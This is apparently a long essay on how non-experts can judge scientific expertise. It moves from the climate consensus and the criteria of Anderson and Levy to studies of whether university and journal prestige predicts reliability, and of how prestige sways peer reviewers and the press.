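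Climate scientists have also found serious mistakes in each other's work. In the 1990s John Christy and Roy Spencer published satellite measurements that showed little or no warming in the lower atmosphere. Other researchers found that the two had not corrected properly for changes in the satellites' orbits, and the corrected measurements show warming. Christy and Spencer remained critics of mainstream climate science, kept their posts and went on publishing.

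Journals and funders probably do put some pressure on scientists to conform, as critics say, and this makes each scientist's agreement weaker evidence. But people with the opposite incentives have reached the same conclusion. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records and reanalysed them with funding partly from a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. By 2012 he had concluded that the warming was real and almost entirely caused by humans. Scientists at the oil company Exxon also predicted the warming accurately in internal studies from the late 1970s onwards, while the company publicly cast doubt on it.

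The consensus is therefore very strong evidence that humans are causing most of the warming. Scientists are less sure how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Someone who cites the 99 percent figure to support a particular carbon tax is using agreement about the cause of warming to answer a question about policy.

### Anderson's criteria

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust about climate change. Her criteria cover individual scientists and whether the trustworthy ones agree:

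| What to judge | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Training in the field, current research in it, use of that research by other specialists, leading roles |
| Honesty | Conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data, misrepresentation of opponents |
| Responsibility | Avoiding peer review, withholding data or methods, repeating refuted claims, promoting crackpot theories |
| Consensus | Reviews of the research, surveys of specialists, reports by scientific academies |

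Anderson ranks experts by how close their work is to the question. A scientist with a doctorate in an unrelated field ranks just above someone with a bachelor's degree in science. Linus Pauling would rank at the top on chemical bonds but much lower on the common cold. She also distrusts scientists who take their ideas to the press before making their case to other experts, as Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons did when they announced cold fusion at a press conference.

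To show that novices can spot an irresponsible arguer, Anderson imagines someone who says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The objector repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener needs no knowledge of fossils to notice that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. If the objector instead says that two of the animals were reptiles, the claim is false but has the form of an answer. She accepts that a novice could not fault it in this way, so the test works only against people who don't address the evidence they are given.

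Anderson then describes what a member of the public would find by searching for "global warming". The Wikipedia article led to reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and to a 2004 review by the historian Naomi Oreskes. Three quarters of the papers in that review accepted human-caused warming, a quarter took no position and none rejected it. Since this information is easy to find, Anderson blames public doubt on irresponsible media, people mixing mainly with those who share their politics, and their tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values. Where specialists have not reached a consensus, she advises novices to suspend judgement.

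### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that meeting criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's is a sign of a good expert. But he argues that novices can't apply these criteria reliably in the disputes where they most need help, because both sides have an answer to every test.

If a novice points to the consensus on climate change, sceptics call it groupthink. To judge whether the sceptics are right, the novice would have to know how much climate scientists *should* rely on one another. All scientists rely on one another to some degree, as Hardwig's physicists did, but the right amount varies from field to field, and Levy thinks only someone who knows the field well can judge it.

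The other tests have similar problems. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, publicly supported campaigns against mainstream climate science, so both sides can cite experts with excellent credentials. Sceptics who take money from industry answer charges of bias by saying that climate scientists depend on grants. Each side also disputes the other's track record. During the COVID-19 pandemic, economists and epidemiologists could not agree on how to count the costs and benefits of lockdowns. Levy says that if a track record were clear enough for novices to judge, the dispute would probably have ended already.

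Levy compares novices who try to settle such disputes to scientists who trespass on other fields. If a physicist's opinion about epidemiology is unreliable, a novice's opinion about which epidemiologist to believe is unlikely to be better. He thinks that in practice people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the experts they appoint, and someone who trusts a television channel that broadcasts doubts about climate change will trust the experts it invites. Both may check credentials carefully and still reach different conclusions because they started with different sources.

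Psychological research supports part of this account. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares Goldman's list with evidence that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier collected on how people judge what others tell them. People already consider whether a speaker has been right before, what the majority thinks and whether the speaker has a reason to be careful. But they also check whether a message fits what they already believe, so two people with different beliefs can make the same checks and trust different experts.

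Levy therefore has little advice for individual novices beyond "trust well". He would rather change their surroundings so that reliable sources are easier to recognise. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers, governments and trade associations found ways to vouch for the quality of goods. He thinks something similar is now needed for information.

### How much a novice can still do

Grundmann offers the best reply to Levy, although he did not write it as one. He recommends that novices start by accepting working scientists as at least minimally expert, because science normally selects people for training and talent and exposes their work to criticism and competition. Novices should then follow the majority view among the relevant scientists, unless they learn that the field has shut out its rivals, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko.

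Levy could answer that this method also begins with trust, this time in science. But this trust doesn't have to rest entirely on somebody's word. As Sagan argued about quantum mechanics, people can see that a science works without understanding it. Success in one field doesn't prove that scientists in another are right, but climate scientists have their own record. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Once they allowed for the actual amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 were consistent with the measurements.

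Levy also expects novices to know more than they need to. Under Goldman's formula, scientists' agreement on a claim counts as evidence if they are even somewhat more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, so a novice doesn't have to know whether the scientists rely on each other to exactly the right degree. Finding out who has studied a question is also much easier than answering it. Viewers of the German debate could have learned from Wikipedia that Wichmann had done research on nitrogen dioxide and that Köhler had not.

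Levy's argument is strongest for people who already distrust universities and scientific journals, because they will probably end up back at the sources they prefer when they apply the criteria. His argument also holds for questions on which specialists disagree, such as the full costs and benefits of lockdowns, where a novice who checked everything on Anderson's list might still have no good reason to pick a side.

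### How journalists might use the criteria

Journalists face the novice's problem every day, and their choices affect which experts everyone else hears. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a paper for the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, the Norwegian science journalist Time (2025) considers whether the philosophers' criteria could help them. Time notes that reporters often deal with claims they can't check by quoting them accurately and leaving responsibility for them with the source. Reporters still have to decide which experts to quote.

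Time suggests that reporters ask how a consensus came about as well as how large it is. For example, a survey showing that most virologists think COVID-19 had a natural origin would be weaker evidence if most of them had relied on a few leading researchers without studying the question. The philosopher Boaz Miller, whom Time cites, adds that the people who agree should share the same standards of evidence and come from varied social backgrounds.

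A reporter can sometimes recognise a false controversy without understanding the science. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, decided that pregnant women with HIV should not receive the drug AZT, and cited a large scientific literature on its dangers. Critical papers did exist, but the sociologist Harry Collins argues that anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most of them were out of date. A leading critic of the drug had also claimed that nobody had proved HIV existed. Levy doubts that novices can make this kind of check, but it would have worked here.

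Other people Time interviewed were less hopeful. The political philosopher Alfred Moore said that "there are no shortcuts", because reporters can't choose sources well without learning something about the subject. Zvi Reich, who studies journalism, was cautiously optimistic about such criteria in 2020 but now thinks they work only "arbitrarily". He recommends that journalists keep a "shadow board", a standing panel of trusted experts from different fields to consult.

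Unlike their readers, journalists can telephone a specialist and ask what might be wrong with a claim. By Goldman's reasoning, they should call someone who had no part in the research and would say if it looked weak. A co-author would probably defend the study whether or not it was right.

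## Expertise and institutional prestige

A novice often knows little about a specialist except where that person works, and may treat a famous university as a recommendation. Goldman's definition of an expert leaves out reputation. Institutional prestige, the standing of a university, laboratory or journal in general opinion, is even further removed from expertise than personal reputation is. A university's prestige concerns the speaker's employer and gives a novice no direct information about the speaker or the claim.

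### What an employer's name is worth

Anyone who believes a claim because it comes from a prestigious university assumes that scientists there are more likely to know the subject, and that scientists who know the subject are more likely to be right. *Merit and placement in the American faculty hierarchy* calls judging people by their institution "guilt or glory by affiliation". It argues that how well academic standing matches merit should be investigated rather than assumed.

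A hypothetical example shows how little a university's prestige might add to a scientist's endorsement. Suppose that 60 percent of the scientists who comment on a subject from a prestigious university are competent in it, compared with 40 percent from an ordinary one. At either university, the competent scientists endorse 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, and the others endorse half of each. A novice who starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false should become about 70 percent confident in it if a scientist from the prestigious university endorses it, and about 63 percent confident if the scientist is from the ordinary one. If the novice knew whether the scientist was competent, the university would make no difference, and the novice's confidence should be 82 percent if the scientist was competent and 50 percent if not.

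Novices can't observe competence directly, but they can often find out whether a speaker has done research on the question that other specialists use. Suppose that 80 percent of competent scientists have such a record and only 10 percent of the others do. The chance that a speaker is competent is then:

| Employer | Record unknown | Has a record in the subject | Has no such record |
|---|---|---|---|
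| Prestigious university | 60% | 92% | 25% |
| Ordinary university | 40% | 84% | 13% |

A scientist at the ordinary university who has studied the question is a much better choice of expert than one at the prestigious university who has not. Once the novice finds a good record, the gap between the universities shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8, so the university's name still makes some difference. If a record identified competent people perfectly, the name would add no further information.

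An employer can also matter for reasons other than the speaker's ability. A laboratory might own a better instrument, or employ statisticians who check results before anyone announces them. This gives the novice a reason to trust the laboratory's results, but not its staff's claims on subjects where they haven't used the instrument or consulted the statisticians.

Universities employ researchers with very different records. Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues (2026), in *Science-wide mapping of institutions based on affiliated authors' impact*, counted the authors at each institution who were in roughly the top 2 percent of their subfield by citations. At Princeton, about 42 percent of established authors were in this group. That share is high enough to make working at Princeton evidence that a scientist is heavily cited, but most established authors there were still outside the group. The institutions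 with the highest shares were mostly research institutes and technology organisations, many of which the public would not think of as prestigious.

### What prestige tracks

Prestige would be better evidence if universities gained it by employing people who are usually right. A common measure of a department's prestige is how many of its doctoral graduates become faculty elsewhere, and it largely agrees with well-known university rankings. By this measure, prestige reflects the judgement of hiring committees, whose members are experts.

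US faculty hiring committees choose most of their colleagues from a small group of universities. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* reports that 80 percent of faculty with American doctorates trained at 20.4 percent of universities, and that five universities trained more than one in eight of them. This concentration alone does not prove that graduates of these universities are far better than everyone else, or that the committees are unfair.

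*Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* argues that neither conclusion follows. When jobs are scarce and only outstanding candidates get them, a small difference in average ability between two groups can produce a large difference in their success rates. In an invented example, ability follows a bell curve in both groups with a standard deviation of 15, and the average is 100 for graduates of ordinary universities and 109 for graduates of elite ones. If only people who score above 145 get jobs, about 82 in 10,000 elite graduates will succeed, compared with about 14 in 10,000 of the others. The elite graduates are six times as likely to get a job, although an elite graduate chosen at random would outscore an ordinary one only about two times in three.

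The same arithmetic means that a novice learns little from the elite degree of someone who already has a job. Among candidates who passed the same demanding test, those from ordinary universities would have an average score of about 149, and those from elite universities about 150. The paper claims only that the unequal numbers can't prove hiring unfair, not that real hiring is this fair.

Faculty at elite universities also publish more, but this does not necessarily mean that they are better scientists. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, investigated the reason using records of 78,802 faculty members at 262 American universities between 2008 and 2017. Those in the most prestigious departments published roughly twice as many papers a year as those in the least prestigious.

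Zhang and colleagues separated the papers that faculty wrote with members of their own research groups, such as doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, from the papers they wrote without them. Faculty averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they normally publish with their groups, and 1.05 in the other 13. But they published almost the same number without group members, 0.74 and 0.78 respectively, so the additional papers came from working with a group.

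Prestigious universities had far more people to staff research groups. In the disciplines where group papers are normal, the top tenth of institutions had on average 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per faculty member as the bottom tenth, and in biology 8.2 times as many. Group members were hardly more productive at prestigious universities than elsewhere.

People who change jobs provide a further test, because they take their abilities with them. Zhang and colleagues studied 778 faculty members who moved in mid-career, and compared those who joined places with more funded researchers to similar people who joined places with fewer. Three to four years later, the first set had research groups that were larger by 0.9 members on average. Groups of the same size also produced about the same number of papers over a career, whether or not the university was prestigious. Zhang and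 colleagues conclude that elite faculty publish more because they have more labour, not greater skill or insight.

This is good evidence that labour matters a great deal, but it doesn't rule out differences in skill. The number of papers that faculty wrote without their groups also rose with prestige, by 0.04 a year for each tenth of the ranking, compared with 0.06 for group papers, so group size does not directly explain about two fifths of the increase. Able scientists may also win the grants that pay for large groups, and Zhang and colleagues had no data on when people received their funding.

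Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang, in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?*, argue that elite universities pay high salaries because they hire the most valued faculty. If so, prestige does reflect something about individuals. But universities may value a scientist partly for publishing many papers, which is easier with a large research group. Garro-Marín and colleagues also found that faculty were as likely to move to a less prestigious university as to a more prestigious one, so a scientist at an ordinary university may have worked at a famous one a few years ago.

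Zhang's findings give novices a reason not to judge scientists by how many papers they have published. Two equally able biologists may publish very different numbers of papers because one has eight funded researchers and the other has one. It is more useful to ask whether a scientist has worked on the question and what other specialists made of the results. Zhang and colleagues counted papers without assessing them, so their study can't show whether papers from elite universities were more likely to be right.

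### Whether prestigious research holds up better

Replications could show whether papers from prestigious universities are right more often, but they are expensive. A large recent project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested claims from 164 papers and found that about 49 percent of the papers replicated. Even 164 papers are too few to compare universities closely. If half the papers had come from prestigious universities and prestige made no difference, a gap of eight percentage points between the two halves would not be surprising.

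Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a computer model to study many more papers. They trained it on the text of papers that other researchers had already tried to replicate, so that it could learn which wording tended to go with successful replication. They then tested it on papers not used in training. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023) reports that the model predicted replication correctly about 75 percent of the time, roughly as well as a prediction market of experts.

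Wu and colleagues then applied the model to 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published over 20 years. The average paper had an estimated 42 percent chance of replicating. The estimate was about 39 percent for experiments and 50 percent for other kinds of study. Personality psychology had a higher estimate than most subfields, at 55 percent.

In Wu and colleagues' model, a paper's estimated chance of replicating was unrelated to the prestige of an author's university or to how often the paper had been cited. The estimate was higher for papers by people who had published more and been cited more, but the first author's seniority made no difference. Wu and colleagues measured publications and citations, not years of work or skill, although Times Higher Education's *Papers that get more media coverage ‘less likely to replicate’* (2023) describes the result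 as a link with "experience and competence".

Papers that received more media attention were less likely to replicate, and Kellogg Insight reports that attention was the strongest correlate of replication failure among published studies. Uzzi's explanation is that the media prefer surprising findings, which are less likely to be true to begin with.

These results fit the table above, in which a scientist's own record matters more than the employer's name. But nobody repeated the 14,126 studies. The results are the model's estimates of what would happen if somebody did, and there are several reasons to be careful with them.

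The least worrying problem is that the model is wrong about a quarter of the time. Suppose that 55 percent of papers from prestigious universities really replicated, compared with 45 percent of the rest, and that the model was right 75 percent of the time about both groups. It would then predict success for 52.5 percent of the prestigious papers and 47.5 percent of the others. Random errors would halve the gap, but five points would still show up clearly in a sample of 14,000. Random errors could hide a slight advantage for prestigious universities, but probably not a large one.

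Errors that depend on who wrote the paper could do more damage. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023), a critical letter in the journal that had published the study, found that the model's estimates were correlated with features such as language style, which do not cause a study to replicate. If authors with long records write in a style that the model scores highly, their papers will get higher scores even if their findings are no more reliable. Differences in style could also hide a real difference in replicability between papers from prestigious universities and papers from elsewhere.

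The letter also reports that some papers appeared more than once in the training data of only 388 studies. This could make a model look more accurate than it is if copies of the same paper end up in both the training and test sets. The letter argues that these problems give a misleading picture of how often psychological research replicates.

All the papers in the sample had also passed review at leading journals. If editors and reviewers were harder on authors from little-known universities, those authors would have needed stronger work to be accepted. Their published papers could then be as reliable as anyone else's even if their rejected ones were worse. The result is therefore most useful for comparing two published psychology papers, where a reader has little reason to prefer the one from the more famous university. It is a poorer guide to unpublished claims or to other sciences.

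### The prestige of journals

Scientists often treat publication in a famous journal as a mark of quality in itself. Journals such as *Nature* and *Science* reject more than 90 percent of submissions, but this selectivity does not appear to make the papers they publish more reliable, according to a review of the research, *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (Brembs, 2018).

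Crystallographers can score a computer model of a molecule by how far it departs from known distances between atoms, adjusting for how difficult the molecule was to study. On this measure, models published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* were significantly worse than average. In a set of 81 studies linking genes to psychiatric traits, those in higher-ranking journals had smaller samples and exaggerated the links more. Higher-ranking journals also published more papers in which spreadsheet software had turned gene names into dates.

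Two of four studies in medicine found that higher-ranking journals met more of the standards for good clinical evidence, and another study found fewer duplicated images in their papers. Brembs nonetheless concludes that the best-known journals are no more reliable than others, and are less reliable in several fields.

Most of this research measures the quality of methods, so it doesn't directly show how many conclusions were false. Higher-ranking journals may also have more gene-name errors simply because they publish longer lists of genes. Still, if famous journals were much better at picking out reliable work, some of these comparisons should have shown it clearly. Their editors may instead be looking for striking results, which will include some that are too good to be true.

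### How famous names affect reviewers

Reviewers should need prestige less than anyone, because they are experts with the whole paper in front of them. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers could ignore it. Two of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42.

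The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. The team had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't look up who had written it. The main comparison uses 313 reviews by people who did not know who the author was when they agreed to review, because a famous name might attract a different kind of reviewer.

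| Recommendation | Smith's name | No name | Inoua's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 23% | 48% | 65% |
| Major revision | 19% | 28% | 25% |
| Minor revision | 38% | 22% | 8% |
| Accept | 21% | 2% | 2% |

The paper was the same in every case, so the differences must come from the names. A first-round rejection matters a great deal at this journal, because 93 percent of papers sent back for revisions instead are eventually published. Huber and colleagues attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait improves people's judgment of everything else about a person. They think favouritism among friends is unlikely, because few reviewers would have known Smith personally.

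The experiment used one paper in one field. Very few authors are as famous as Smith, so an ordinary professor's name would probably have a smaller effect. Smith and Inoua worked at the same university, so the experiment measured the effect of personal fame rather than affiliation.

The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published the best-known experiment on affiliation in 1982. They resubmitted 12 articles to the leading American psychology journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. All the original authors had worked in prestigious departments. Peters and Ceci gave them invented names and employers, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and made small changes to the titles and opening paragraphs. Editors or reviewers recognised three of the articles. The journals reviewed the other nine as new and rejected eight of them, often for what reviewers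 called serious flaws in the methods.

Critics pointed out that the experiment had no control group. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under prestigious names, so nobody knows how many of those the journals would have rejected. The journals turned down about 80 percent of submissions. If they had rejected papers at random at that rate, they would have had about a 44 percent chance of rejecting at least eight of the nine. Reviewers might also have found the work less new than it had been two years earlier, even if they did not remember the article.

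The objections are strong enough that the study can't establish a bias against unknown institutions. But the critics' alternative explanation weakens the case for trusting prestigious journals. If the second verdict was nearly random, the first probably was too, so an article's appearance in a leading journal was weak evidence of its quality.

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin published a better test of the effect of affiliation in 2017. Each paper submitted to a computer science conference went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who could not. Reviewers who could see them had 1.58 times the odds of recommending a paper from a top university for acceptance. If such a paper had a 20 percent chance of a favourable recommendation from a reviewer who could not see them, it would have about a 28 percent chance from one who could. The effect was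 about the same for papers by famous authors and larger for papers from top companies.

Some experiments find a more complicated pattern. The economist Rebecca Blank's 1991 study of the *American Economic Review* found that hiding authors' identities made little difference to authors at the very top universities or at low-ranking ones, and mainly hurt those at universities just below the top.

Language models used as evaluators also favour prestigious affiliations. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, found that four small or older models scored candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about 0.3 points out of 10 higher than otherwise identical candidates from an unranked university. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites several simulations of peer review with similar results.

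### Whether reviewers were using reputation as information

Favouring famous authors can be reasonable for a reviewer. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* explains that the sociologist Robert Merton thought other scientists had in effect already validated the work of eminent researchers by judging their earlier work. A reviewer also has to trust that the authors collected the data honestly and reported all of it, and a long, clean record is some evidence that they did.

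Reviewers who saw no name still had to allow for the possibility that the author was a beginner, a Nobel laureate or anyone in between, so their reviews do not show what people thought of the paper by itself. If reputation is useful information, reviewers who learn that the author is a laureate should be more favourable than reviewers who see no name, and those who learn that the author is a beginner should be less favourable. The defence therefore predicts the order that Huber and colleagues observed, and the reviews without a name do not refute it.

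The size of the differences doesn't settle the matter either. When no author was named, 48 percent of reviewers rejected the paper, so many reviewers may have been close to the line between rejecting it and asking for revisions. A modest change in each reviewer's opinion could then have changed many recommendations. There is also no independent measure of the paper's quality, so nobody can say which group of reviewers judged it most accurately.

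The reviewers' answers to more specific questions are harder to defend. Huber and colleagues asked them to rate six things about the paper, including whether it was well organised and whether its figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers who saw Smith's name rated the paper higher on all six than reviewers who saw no name, and those who saw Inoua's name rated the figures and tables lower. Smith's past work might be a reason to trust data that reviewers can't inspect, but it is no reason to think better of a table in front of them. The differences in ratings look much more like a halo effect than a careful use of information.

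In 2016 the surgeon Kanu Okike and colleagues published an experiment in which they sent reviewers for an orthopaedics journal an invented manuscript with deliberate mistakes. Some reviewers saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons listed as its authors, and others saw no names. Among those who saw the names, 87 percent recommended accepting the manuscript, compared with 68 percent of the others. Both groups found few of the mistakes. The experiment shows that reviewers will recommend a flawed paper more readily when they believe that famous people wrote it. It can't show how often trusting a famous author misleads reviewers, because the researchers deliberately put famous names on a flawed paper.

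Even a reviewer who gives reputation the right weight can mislead an editor who already knows who wrote the paper. Suppose an author's record makes the odds 3 to 1 that a new paper is sound, and the contents leave two reviewers undecided. The editor should be 75 percent confident in the paper. But if each reviewer triples the odds because of the author's name, and the editor takes their reports as judgements of the contents and then triples the odds again for the name, the odds become 27 to 1. The editor ends up 96 percent confident, having counted the same record three times. The editor needs each reviewer's opinion of the contents alone, which is easier to give when the authors' names are hidden.

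A novice may reasonably use an author's record when nothing better is available. But that record partly depends on how earlier reviewers reacted to the author's name. Merton called the tendency for credit to go to people who already have it the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences chose their own rules, so other differences between them may explain some of this gap. But if seeing the names causes it, a famous scientist will publish more easily than an equally good newcomer, and each publication will make the next reviewer slightly more likely to accept the scientist's work.

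## University affiliation as a filter in the press

Unlike journal reviewers, who judge the papers that editors send them, reporters have to choose from everything that journals publish. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined 20.9 million journal articles from 2012 to 2019, or about 7,000 a day. A reporter who spent ten minutes on each would need about 50 days of round-the-clock work to cover one day's papers.

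Mainstream news outlets mentioned only 3.3 percent of these articles, even though the database tracked more than 4,300 outlets. Scientists published more papers every year, but the number in the news hardly changed. Reporters need a quick way to decide which papers to open, and the name of a university is one of the few things about a paper they can recognise without knowing the field.

### What mainstream outlets cover

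Yang and colleagues ranked universities by a list from US News, in which a quarter of each score depends on reputation and much of the rest on publications and citations. They then compared what the top 50 universities published with what the press reported:

| | Share belonging to the top 50 universities |
|---|---|
| Papers published | 21.3% |
| Citations by other papers | 31.3% |
| Coverage on Twitter (now X) | 30.5% |
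| Coverage in mainstream media | 42.7% |

If these shares hold for the whole sample, mainstream outlets covered about 6.6 percent of papers from the top 50 universities and 2.4 percent of papers from everywhere else, a nearly threefold difference. Part of the difference arises because other scientists cite papers from the top 50 more often. Relative to their citations, those papers still got about 1.6 times as much coverage as the rest.

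Reporters seem to be good at finding influential research. The most cited tenth of papers appeared in the mainstream media 3.8 times as often as expected by chance, and papers that got into the news within about a year of publication tended to collect many citations later. But influential papers can still be wrong, and press coverage may itself add to a paper's citations.

Yang and colleagues found that papers from higher-ranked universities got more press coverage, even in regressions that adjusted for journal, year, field, team size, the authors' earlier citations and the paper's own citations. The regressions also adjusted for novelty, measured by how far a paper's references combine journals that other papers rarely cite together.

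Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. If scientists cite a paper partly because it comes from Harvard, it may be weaker than an equally cited paper from elsewhere, and the regressions would then understate how much the press favours Harvard. However, the regressions did not adjust for country. Many of the top 50 universities are American or British, and newspapers like domestic stories, so some of the apparent preference for prestige may be a preference for domestic universities.

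Mainstream outlets favored the most elite universities less when they mentioned papers more than a year old than when they mentioned new ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that journalists use prestige as a cue when a paper is new and need it less once its importance has become clear. This is a reasonable way to use prestige, since nobody has yet cited or repeated a brand-new study. But university press offices also promote new papers much more than old ones, which could produce the same pattern even if reporters ignored affiliation.

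### Whom reporters quote

Reporters also choose which experts to quote, and they had to do so quickly when Covid-19 appeared. *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (Dorn et al., 2023) examines 66,368 pandemic articles that six American outlets, from the Huffington Post to Breitbart, published between January and July 2020. Software picked out quotations that gave both a speaker's name and an organisation. Among the organisations it could classify, federal agencies supplied about 60 percent of the speakers and universities about 22 percent.

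About half of the mentions of academic experts were of people at the top 50 universities in a ranking of 400. This tilt toward top universities was slightly stronger in left-leaning outlets than in right-leaning ones. These figures are approximate because the software made mistakes. It got 13 wrong out of 100 academic quotations that the researchers checked by hand.

Leading universities employ many medical researchers, so reporters who cared only about expertise would also have quoted them often. Dorn and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at 48 universities with highly ranked schools of public health. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly reporters spread their attention. It is 0 if every university gets the same number of mentions and close to 1 if a single university gets them all. The coefficient was 0.568 for universities in general and 0.537 for those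 with the public health schools. They concluded that reporters responded more to a university's "brand name" than to its expertise in the relevant field.

The Gini coefficient can't support that conclusion by itself, because it measures how concentrated the mentions are, not why they are concentrated. If most leading coronavirus specialists worked at three universities and reporters called only those specialists, mentions would be very concentrated even if no reporter cared about prestige. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare the number of qualified experts at each university with the number of quotations. The study does show that newspaper readers heard from a narrow group of universities during the pandemic.

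### An experiment with 181 journalists

An experiment can vary the university while holding everything else about a study constant. In *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?*, Bottesini and colleagues (2023) asked 181 journalists, most of them American, to rate short descriptions of invented psychology studies. The researchers varied the prestige of the university, the number of participants, how well the participants represented the population, and the *p*-value, a measure of how surprising the result would be if there were no real effect.

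The Journalist's Resource's *How do science journalists decide whether a psychology study is worth covering?* reprints one of the study descriptions that journalists rated. It begins with scientists at Harvard University announcing that 550 undergraduates had either done a breathing exercise or spent five minutes answering questions about themselves. Those who answered questions then did better in a game that rewarded cooperation. Each journalist read eight such paragraphs, out of a set of 22, and rated how trustworthy and how newsworthy each finding was.

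The university's prestige had no effect on either rating. A larger sample raised both by about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, and the results for the other two factors were inconclusive. The lack of a prestige effect is more impressive because the team thought prestige might matter especially in this setting, where the journalists had so little else to go on. Godoy Bottesini (2022) explains this reasoning in *Research Practices in Psychology and How We Communicate About Them*, the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the work.

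The participants may not have been typical. The researchers recruited them through the professional network of Christie Aschwanden, a science journalist on the team who has written often about psychology studies that failed to replicate, and suspected that people in her network would know more than most about weak research. About 62 percent of the participants had studied natural or physical sciences at university. The participants also knew they were in a study. A general reporter an hour from deadline might pay more attention to a name like Harvard.

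An effect too small to show up in the ratings could also matter in practice, because newsrooms cover so few papers. Suppose newsworthiness follows a bell curve and the press reports the top 3.3 percent. If a famous university's name raised a paper's newsworthiness by a tenth of a standard deviation, its chance of coverage would rise to 4.1 percent, an increase of about a quarter. But the gap in Yang's data, between 2.4 and 6.6 percent, is much larger. It would take a shift of nearly half a standard deviation, which should have shown up in eight ratings from each of 181 journalists.

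So if these journalists are typical, most of the gap must have another cause. Papers from leading universities may differ in ways that make them more newsworthy, or other people may have favoured them before a reporter made any decision. In the experiment, every description reached the journalist in the same way and with equal prominence, which is not true of real papers.

### Press offices, journals and news releases

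Many reporters first hear of a study through a news release. In *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research*, Alex, Ji and Flad (2025) studied releases on EurekAlert!, a service where universities and journals pay to post announcements. Journalists can read some of these releases, along with the papers, before publication, which gives them time to prepare a story. The researchers checked whether any of 15 American news sources had covered 1,155 archaeology papers published in seven journals between 2015 and 2020.

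The news sources covered 71 percent of the papers that had a release on EurekAlert! (158 of 224) and 22 percent of those that did not (209 of 931). After adjusting for the journal, the year, the region and whether the paper was about the Palaeolithic, Alex and colleagues found that a release multiplied the odds of coverage by a little over four. For a paper with a 22 percent chance of coverage, a release would raise that chance to about 54 percent, or about two and a half times the original probability.

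Even that figure may exaggerate the effect of a release, because press officers choose papers they expect reporters to like, and reporters would have found some of those papers anyway. The study also has a possible conflict of interest, because the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs EurekAlert! and publishes *Science Advances*, the journal in which the study appeared. Library Learning Space (2025) notes that the news service and the journal operate independently and that the service has no influence over the journal's editors.

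Alex and colleagues did not record the researchers' affiliations, so their study can't show that famous universities benefit more from releases. They do point out that some researchers work at places with no press office or no money for the fees. Unequal access to releases could reconcile Yang's findings with Bottesini's. Suppose that rich universities issue releases for 40 percent of their papers and other universities for 10 percent. Suppose also that reporters ignore affiliation and cover 54 percent of the papers with a release and 22 percent of those without. They will then cover about 35 percent of the papers from rich universities and 25 percent of the others, even though they favoured neither group.

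Journals are another early stage at which prestige could matter. The 15 news sources covered 41 of the 42 archaeology papers in *Nature* and 46 of the 50 in *Science*, but only 112 of the 611 in *Antiquity*, a specialist journal. In Yang's much larger sample, papers in the top 50 journals got nearly seven times as much mainstream coverage as the average paper. Bottesini's participants also often mentioned the journal's prestige when asked how they judge a finding. If reviewers are more lenient with well-known universities, as the experiment at the computer science conference suggests, a reporter who trusts *Nature* and ignores affiliations will still pass on the reviewers' preference.

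Journals can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Yang's regressions adjust for the journal each paper appeared in. Something after publication must also favour leading universities. Press offices are a plausible explanation, suggested by Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012) in *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*. They found 47 studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the 1990s that at least one newspaper had reported. Studies from higher-ranked universities got more newspaper articles, and university rank accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Journal prestige accounted for only 6 percent, which was too little to rule out chance.

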